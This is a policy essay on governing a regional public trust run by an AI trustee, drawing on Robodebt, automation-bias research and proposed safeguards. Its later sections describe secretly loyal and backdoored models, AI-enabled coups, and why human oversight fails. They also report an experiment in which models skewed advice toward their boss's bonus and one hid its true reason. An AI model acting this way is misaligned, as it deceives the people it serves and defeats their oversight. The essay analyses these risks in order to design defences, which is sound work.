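A faulty rule in an automated system can harm everyone on file, whereas a careless official can harm a few hundred people a year. The trust's power utility carries this risk, but closing the furnace does not, because it is a single decision. If the AI trustee had the utility disconnect late payers automatically, and the payment records were wrong, thousands of homes could lose power within one billing period. Automated mistakes can also be easier to find afterwards, because people can use the records to trace which cases a rule affected. Australia was able to identify hundreds of thousands of people for refunds, which would have been harder if hundreds of officials had each made different mistakes.

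All three governments expected people with little money and few records to prove that the state was wrong. In the figures, a person who gave up looked the same as one who owed the money, so errors looked like successes. An AI trustee could create the same problem by treating a lack of objections as evidence that a decision was sound. Residents can't easily check an estimate they haven't seen, so the trust should have to prove its figures before it does anything irreversible.

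People inside both governments recognised the problems with Robodebt and the Dutch affair early, but those with the power to act did not want to hear about them, so better detection alone would not have stopped either. The Australian Ombudsman also relied on information from the departments it was investigating. An auditor of an AI trustee would need direct access to the AI's records and its engineers, because the AI would otherwise supply the evidence about its own conduct.

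These cases are imperfect evidence about an AI trustee. A lawyer in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* notes that Robodebt was not technically an AI system. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the commission called it "extremely rigid" because only human intervention could change its rules. The Dutch model did learn, but it only selected cases for officials to review. A current AI that read the Australian law would probably notice that an annual average can't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

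Officials also chose these systems and defended them. The royal commission found dishonesty and collusion among the people who ran Robodebt, so the scheme is better evidence about governments that use software to carry out bad policy than about software that makes policy. An AI that didn't need to please a minister might have stopped the scheme sooner, but one trained by its supplier to cut costs might have defended income averaging as persistently as the officials did.

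The cases also weaken the claim that human office-holders guarantee accountability. People held every relevant office, and the victims still waited years. The states paid most of the eventual redress from their own assets, with the help of courts and public inquiries, and none of this requires the decision-maker to be human. Having human decision-makers mattered more for establishing blame, because the royal commission could question 115 witnesses about what they had known and compare their answers with the documents they wrote at the time. An AI's log might be more complete than a witness's memory, but only if it recorded the system's real reasons.

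### Rights to reasons, appeal and human review

People harmed by a public body usually have rights they can use before any inquiry begins. In many countries the body must give reasons for a decision against them, and they can appeal or ask a court to review it. The court generally considers whether the decision was lawful and procedurally fair, not whether it was wise. It might overturn a plant closure that rested on an obvious misreading of the evidence, but not one that gave jobs too little weight. Courts may also decline to review a trust's purely commercial decisions, even when the state owns the trust.

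In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, restricts automated decisions about a person made without human involvement if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Where such decisions are allowed, the person can generally ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these rules broadly. In 2023 it held that an automated credit score can count as a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In 2025, in the case of a woman refused a €10-a-month phone contract, it held that a person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a mathematical formula alone is not enough.

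The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" uses, which include deciding who receives public benefits and whom an employer dismisses. Organisations that use such systems must assign competent people to oversee them. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions about them. That right depends on the same definition of high risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on it before the postponed rules apply. The right does not cover AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity.

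These rights would cover most of what happened in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan, but not the closure of the furnace, because they protect people only from decisions about them as individuals. Steelworkers could ask for human review if an AI chose 100 of the 500 to keep and rejected them, but not if it dismissed all 500, since it would have made no individual choices. An older EU directive on collective redundancies is more useful here. It requires an employer to consult the workers' representatives and give them its reasons, even if a controlling owner made the decision, so it would apply if a trust owned the steelworks. The directive gives workers no veto, but their representatives might well ask why the repair cost $400 million.

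Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended similar protections for automated government decisions, including a clear route to review, a plain-language explanation and publication of the rules and algorithms. It also recommended a body with the power to audit such systems. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms now under way protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes of such harm. Carney is a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging helped prompt the legal advice that officials ignored in 2018.

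The value of a right to human review also depends on whether the reviewer really examines the case. Review works best when the reviewer can obtain new evidence, has time to study it and can suspend the decision. The trust's deed could grant such a review where the law does not. It could require the AI to publish its figures before any closure and forbid demolition for 60 days, so that an engineer could compare the $400 million with the original estimate while the furnace was still standing.

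## Whether people could supervise, replace or remove an AI in charge

Sixty days is plenty of time for the engineer to compare two numbers, but if the AI's last forty estimates were right, the engineer may approve the next one without opening the original file. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Any plan for supervising an AI trustee depends on how strong this tendency is and whether a trust can reduce it.

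### Over-reliance on machine advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

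| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the figures measure how people respond to advice they think comes from an AI. The effect might be smaller in a hospital using a real product.

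Teaching people about AI's faults doesn't necessarily stop them from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, and the others scored 84.9%.

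The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a mistake if correcting it took extra work, or if they already thought well of AI. A trustee who doubts the AI's forecast for the furnace also faces extra work, because they have to commission another forecast, whereas approving the AI's forecast only takes a vote.

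*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited people online, who had little stake in the task and good reason to rush. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing tasks from their own field, and three others that used such experts found only weak effects. This is encouraging, because trustees would be making decisions about real jobs and could be sued. But many of the studies that found bias asked people to make forecasts, which are hard to check, and trustees deal with many forecasts.

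Some groups also resist bad advice better than others. Cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the general public (3.9% against 9.0%), according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). But they were no more willing than the public to follow correct advice.

Supervising an AI agent is harder than checking a single answer, because the mistake may have happened many steps earlier. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by checking only the finished work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident in the result but missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular work. A better display may not help much. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*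 (2026), a new interface that listed the agent's assumptions let people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

Suppose the AI sends the region's trustees 80 papers a year and four contain a serious mistake. The trustees would miss about two of the four if they did as well as the most experienced radiologists, and about three if they did as badly as the inexperienced ones.

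### Green on human oversight

Governments often try to limit the dangers of automated decisions by requiring human oversight. Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

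Green argues that most people can't do the oversight these policies require. They follow an algorithm's bad advice, and when they override the algorithm they often make decisions worse. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. US judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which inflated detention rates. People may also trust a wrong recommendation more if it comes with an explanation.

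A requirement that fails can also do harm, because it makes a bad system look safe. Officials can praise the algorithm when it works and blame its operator when it doesn't. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigators. In the region, a minister who wanted an AI in charge could tell residents that seven people approve everything it does, then blame those seven if it closed the furnace by mistake.

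Green thinks that better training can't fully solve this. An organisation usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to catch its errors, although judging a prediction is harder than making one. Green's argument is convincing for a forecast of the port's traffic in 2040, but some mistakes are easier to catch than to avoid. Staff who forecast less well than the AI could still notice an extra zero in a repair estimate.

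Green would therefore require an agency that wants to use an algorithm to explain in writing why it suits the decision, and to show by experiment that people can supervise it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the algorithm before the agency could adopt it. People would make any decision that needs a lot of discretion, with an algorithm's help only if research showed that the help improved the result. Most of a trustee's decisions, including the one about the furnace, need that much discretion.

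After appointing the AI, the trust could keep testing the trustees who supervise it. Each year an auditor could add ten papers with known mistakes to the 80 real ones, withdraw the flawed papers before anyone acted on them, and publish how many the trustees had caught. If the trustees caught only three, residents would know that human approval was mostly a formality.

### The person who signs for a fee

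A law that requires a human signature gives an institution a reason to pay someone to approve whatever the machine produces. Green points out that almost any human involvement satisfies the letter of a ban on "solely" automated decisions. The nominee directors LoPucki describes already sell a similar service.

Even an honest signer may not have time to check board papers properly. Suppose each paper takes three days. One trust's eighty papers a year would take 240 days, close to a full working year. A professional who signed for ten trusts would have 800 papers and, with 250 eight-hour days, two and a half hours for each. That is enough time to read the AI's summary but not to question the engineer who wrote the estimate.

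An auditor could check whether signers are doing their job by planting mistakes in the documents they review, then counting how many mistakes they catch and how many sound documents they reject. This is a better test than counting refusals. Some official guidance treats a human who nearly always agrees with the machine as no safeguard, but even a careful signer would often agree with a good AI, and someone lazy could refuse a few documents at random.

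The trust should also consider who hires the signer. If a minister who favours the AI renews the contract each year, a signer who objects will soon lose the job. A court or an elected assembly could instead appoint human trustees for a single long term, with pay that does not depend on what they approve.

### Who controls the machine

Even if trustees watch the AI closely, somebody else could change what it does. For example, an update from the supplier can alter the AI's judgment overnight, with or without bad intent. The trust could require notice of each update and keep the old version until the new one had passed the trust's tests, but it would go without security fixes in the meantime.

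The staff who choose the AI's data can influence it without any technical skill. On the earlier figures, closing the furnace would gain the trust $50,000 a year for each job lost. If they left the losses at the port and the utility out of the data, the gain would look like $120,000. An intruder with a stolen password could do the same.

A minister might influence the AI without giving it any improper instruction. In an experiment reported in *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026), eight AI models advised an invented company in 5,757 trials. The chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In some trials the company was on course to reach the target, and in others it was $30,000 short, a gap it could close by cutting research or marketing. Each model was told in two sentences whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor,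 and was always told to be objective.

When the bonus was at risk, the models recommended cutting more of the budget. The share they recommended cutting rose by 8.1 percentage points when they reported to the chief executive, 3.5 when they reported to the board and 4.3 when they reported to the auditor. In a follow-up, the share rose by 12.2 points when the bonus would go to the AI's own boss and 4.2 when it would go to another executive. One model wrote in its private reasoning that a cut would secure the bonus, but that the bonus should not drive the decision. It then recommended the cut on other grounds without mentioning the bonus.

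The effect was modest, and only five of the eight models clearly shifted when they reported to the chief executive. The difference between the chief executive and the auditor alone was small enough to be chance. The models were also well behind today's best. Still, if the region's AI reported to a minister who faced an election in May, it might find reasons to keep the furnace open until June without being asked.

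Somebody could also deliberately build a loyalty into the AI. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal AI as one that advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing. Researchers have already trained experimental models with secret loyalties that auditors can't detect by questioning the model. According to the same paper, one widely used model systematically consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar treat hidden loyalties as one of the main ways a small group could use AI to seize power. They worry about armies and governments, but a trust that controls a region's electricity would also be worth capturing.

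### One compromised system and one corrupt trustee

On a board of seven trustees, a developer who wants to buy the steelworks' land cheaply must corrupt at least four. If each trustee has a 5% chance of giving in, and their choices are unrelated, the chance that at least four give in is about 1 in 5,000. If a single AI makes the decision and is as likely to give in as each trustee, the chance is 1 in 20. Giving all seven seats to copies of that AI would leave the chance at 1 in 20, because whatever corrupted one copy would corrupt the others.

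Real trustees are less independent than this, because they may belong to the same party or defer to the same chair. But the developer also has to approach them, and any of them might report the approach. If each has a 30% chance of doing so, a developer who approaches four has only a 24% chance of not being reported. Fewer people might know about a change to an AI.

Once somebody suspects a problem, an AI is easier to investigate than a human trustee. Investigators can give the same papers to an earlier copy of the AI and compare the decisions, whereas they can't rerun a board meeting with an honest trustee in place of a bribed one. If the earlier copy is sound, the trust can switch back to it within hours. This won't work if nobody kept a copy, or if the AI had a hidden loyalty from the start.

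### Gradual disempowerment

Residents who discover that the AI is serving somebody else still need the power to remove it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose such power slowly, without any AI seizing it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy.
2. They also serve people because they need them as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
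3. As AI takes over this work, institutions will need people less and have less reason to serve them.
4. Competition will push institutions to make the change anyway, because those that keep people in charge will fall behind.

Even a dictator needs human police, who may refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear to "rentier states", which get income from sources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens' taxes and consent.

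The region's trust could have a similar effect. Suppose the regional government now raises $4 billion a year from taxes on wages and receives $200 million from the trust. If unhappy residents went on strike or moved away, and total wages fell by 10%, the government would lose $400 million. Suppose AI later does most of the work, so that taxes on wages bring in $400 million and the trust supplies $3.8 billion. The same fall in wages would then cost the government only $40 million. It would have less financial reason to listen to residents and more to listen to whoever controlled the trust.

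Sharing the trust's income with residents would protect their living standards, but could make those who lived on the payments reluctant to challenge the AI that set them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state gains economic leverage over its citizens when it hands out the wealth that AI creates.

The main reply, from Trammell and Ho's *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), is that rich countries already make large payments to people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly, and that no law of nature prevents this from continuing. This shows that economic usefulness isn't the only thing that protects people. But most working voters expect to grow old, so pensions have many supporters who still work. Nobody has yet seen a society in which hardly anyone's labour matters. Norway is a more hopeful example, since oil made it rich without ending its democracy, although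 its democracy predated the oil.

Another reply is that companies ultimately exist to serve their human owners and customers. The blogger Scott Alexander, who imagined an economy of robot companies owned by other robot companies in *Ascended Economy?*, thought that humans should always remain the "stockholders of last resort". But he saw two weak points. If each company in a chain of a hundred departs slightly from the goals of the one before it, the last may be doing something that no human wants. A philanthropist might also deliberately set up a charity with no humans in control. Alexander thought such charities would matter little as long as they held little of the world's money. But a purpose trust that owned a region's main industries would greatly affect that region.

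*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts like this one because they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would give people time to notice what they were losing, but there is little sign of one in recent progress. The argument also doesn't require every step to happen. If residents lost only the ability to run the utility without AI, they would find it much harder to dismiss the trustee.

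### Giving citizens control over capital

If residents lose bargaining power as workers, they could gain some as owners. Trammell and Ho, who write for Epoch AI, rank the main proposals for sharing AI's wealth by how much control they give citizens over the machines and companies that produce it:

| Proposal | What citizens control |
|---|---|
| Basic income | Only their votes for politicians, who tax and regulate companies |
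| State fund | The same, plus the state's votes as a shareholder |
| Personal shares | Their own dividends and shareholder votes |
| Personal shares with "kill switches" | The same, plus a device that can direct, shut down or destroy particular equipment |

The region's trust is a kind of state fund. If it were worth $20 billion, it could instead give each resident shares worth $10,000. No minister could then vote on the residents' behalf, and a majority of residents could replace the board. The trust would have to restrict share sales, because otherwise a company controlled by an AI could buy the votes of anyone who needed cash.

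Personal shares also have a drawback, because few people with one vote in 2 million would study a repair estimate. Many would let an AI assistant vote for them, and if most chose the same assistant, its supplier would control the trust. Trammell and Ho accept that an active, democratic state fund might in some ways give citizens more control than individually owned shares would.

The kill switch proposal is mainly meant to illustrate how far direct control could go, and it comes with a warning of immense risks. Owners could stop their machines, which would give them the leverage of a strike even when nobody needed their labour. This would be a terrible idea for the region's power station, because one angry group could cut off a hospital's electricity. A safer version would let residents withdraw the AI's authority without stopping the turbines.

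### Safeguards for the region's trust

The trust deed could limit the AI's authority by reserving certain decisions for human trustees, such as plant closures, sales of companies, changes of AI supplier and any commitment above $20 million. If 12 of the year's 80 proposals qualified, the trustees would have about 20 working days for each. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports similar views from companies that build AI agents. Anthropic and Perplexity have both warned that people who see too many approval requests start to approve them without looking, and Microsoft argues for sending people only the important or uncertain ones.

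Reserved decisions take longer, so the trust might miss a good price while the trustees deliberated. Managers could also get round the limit by splitting a $60 million project into four smaller ones, unless the deed counted related spending together. An AI that can't close the furnace could still cut repairs to it year after year until closure was the only choice left, so the deed would need to reserve large cuts in maintenance for the trustees too.

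An independent auditor could test the AI for bias and hidden loyalties, but the audit would be of little use if the AI's supplier chose the auditor. Suppose the AI favours a secret ally in one decision out of 200. A test of 100 realistic decisions would have a 39% chance of including such a case. The auditor would need about 600 decisions for a 95% chance, which would cost $3 million at $5,000 each. Even then, the auditor might not recognise the case, since a sale to a secret ally can look like any other sale. It would therefore make sense to concentrate on decisions that could benefit the supplier, a minister or a large bidder.

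A second AI from another supplier could check the first. If each gave the wrong answer to 10% of yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on 18% of the questions, or about 14 of the year's 80 papers. The trustees could study those 14 closely. Both systems would be wrong about the same paper less than once a year on average, but more often if they had been trained on similar data or if the same clerk had chosen their files.

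Some evidence suggests that this kind of warning helps. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw a figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light, based on ratings from three other families of AI, that indicated how far to trust each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, but because they saw both, the trial can't show how much the traffic light contributed. The trust would have to pay for both systems and for the staff who resolved disagreements. Costs would vary by model. For example, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems with almost the same accuracy, but to reach a given reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6%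 of the other's.

Fixed terms would make removal the default. The deed could appoint the AI for two years and tell the trust's banks and companies to refuse its instructions after that date unless the human trustees had renewed its authority. Removing it would then require neither its cooperation nor an off switch like the one Kargieman proposed. The trust would have to repeat its tests every two years, and a new AI might abandon a project that its predecessor had half finished. Fixed terms would fail if only the current AI could make sense of the records and contracts, because the trustees would depend on it and renew it whatever they thought of it. They could reduce this risk by having a rival AI make the trust's decisions as an exercise, without carrying them out, for the last three months of each term.

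The trust also needs people who can govern it without any AI. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that people who oversee AI agents may gradually lose the skills to do so. The trust could keep a reserve team that takes over for two weeks twice a year, once in midwinter, when demand for power is highest. A team of 25 people at $120,000 each would cost $3 million a year, or $1.50 per resident. These takeovers would be a poor test if the team secretly consulted another copy of the AI, or if the utility's managers could not work without it.

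The reserve team would look like waste in a year when nothing went wrong. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. The deed should therefore require the trust to pay for the team automatically, so that keeping it does not depend on an annual budget vote.

Finally, residents could have the right to recall the AI. Suppose the region has 1.5 million voters and 75,000 signatures force a vote. At $4 per voter, the vote would cost $6 million. The AI, or a minister who wanted to keep it, could try to win by paying every resident an extra $100 beforehand, which would cost the trust $200 million. To prevent this, the deed could freeze special payments and large sales once a petition had 25,000 signatures.

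Voters might remove a good AI for an unpopular decision, just as they sometimes remove good politicians. A minister who wanted the trust's money might also campaign for a recall, so the deed should give the reserve team control after a recall, for a year at most, until residents elect new trustees. Many voters would want to know whether the heating would stay on without the AI, so the trust could publish the results of its last midwinter rehearsal.
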